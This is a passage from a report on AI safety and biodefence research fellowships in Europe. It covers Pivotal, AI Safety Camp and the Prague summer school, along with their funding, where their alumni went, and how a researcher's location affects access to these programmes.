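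Pivotal also gave biosecurity its own programme, the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, which first ran from 3 August to 2 October 2026, again for nine weeks in London. It concentrated on detecting and responding to dangerous outbreaks once prevention has failed, and did not require a background in biology. Pivotal expected the approach it used for AI safety to work well in biodefence, and thought so few people worked in the field that even one cohort would matter a lot. With separate programmes, Pivotal no longer has its original single fellowship for students interested in any global catastrophe, though it still works on more than AI.

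The published record of what Pivotal's alumni do next is better than CHERI's, but incomplete. Häberli and colleagues list the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and several research groups as destinations. A few alumni founded organisations, including PRISM Evals and Catalyze Impact, and others began doctorates. Two of the institutions named are in continental Europe, the Swiss technical university EPFL and the Max Planck institutes, which are mainly in Germany, so some alumni do go to the continent or stay there after the fellowship. The list doesn't give numbers or separate the Swiss cohorts from the London ones. Comparing the two would have been the best way to find out whether moving made the fellowship more effective.

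### Research and teaching on the continent since 2024

None of the three programmes that brought researchers to Switzerland and Prague in 2023 seems to have done so again. AI Safety Camp, now online, was the most established research programme that a student in Bern or Brno could join without moving.

The camp says it is for new researchers outside the Bay Area and London. Participants can join from home alongside a degree or a job. The organisers saw an advantage in relying on project leads instead of mentors, because other programmes compete for the same few senior researchers. The camp looks for people who might become well known later and helps them plan a project. The drawback is that a project lead may have only a little more experience than the team.

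AI Safety Camp runs on very little money. *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* asked for up to $300,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund and raised $45,115. It estimated that $40,000 would be enough to organise 25 projects, or $1,600 each. Pivotal's 2024 grant would have paid for nearly 250 projects at that price, but a Pivotal fellow gets a stipend, a research manager and a desk near people who might hire them, while the camp's cheapest budget includes no stipends. Even so, a donor who wants to reach people far from any hub can reach many more of them through the camp.

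Some of those people have done well. In the comments on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, a researcher at Apollo credited the 2022 online camp with bringing them into the field, and thought no other formal programme at the time could have done the same. The organisers then checked their records and found six alumni at Apollo, including both co-founders. Organisers naturally want to talk about alumni like these, and six is a small share of several hundred participants. But Apollo was one of the organisations whose presence made LISA attractive to Pivotal, so part of the London network that drew the Swiss fellowship away had come through a camp that began on the continent.

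AI Safety Camp wanted a larger budget of $313,000, which would have paid for three organisers and given most participants a modest stipend. A stipend matters more to students without savings or parental support, so the cheaper version probably excludes some of the people that an open online programme is supposed to reach.

Prague's main summer event, the Human Aligned AI Summer School, is for teaching. Epistea listed it in 2023 among the projects it supported. Over a few days of lectures and discussion, participants can learn what alignment researchers work on and meet some of them. A physicist might decide to apply to PIBBSS after attending, and a student can learn which questions would interest a mentor. But participants don't have time to carry out a project, so the school cannot replace the six weeks that PIBBSS's fellows spent in Prague in 2023.

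Universities probably provide more summer research than the named programmes do. A professor who works on AI safety can take on a student for the summer and pay them from an ordinary research grant without calling it a fellowship. These positions don't appear in the accounts of effective altruist funders, so the departure of CHERI and PIBBSS is not evidence that summer research on AI safety stopped in continental Europe. A student at a large technical university may find such a position easier to get than a place at Pivotal, if somebody in the department works on the subject.
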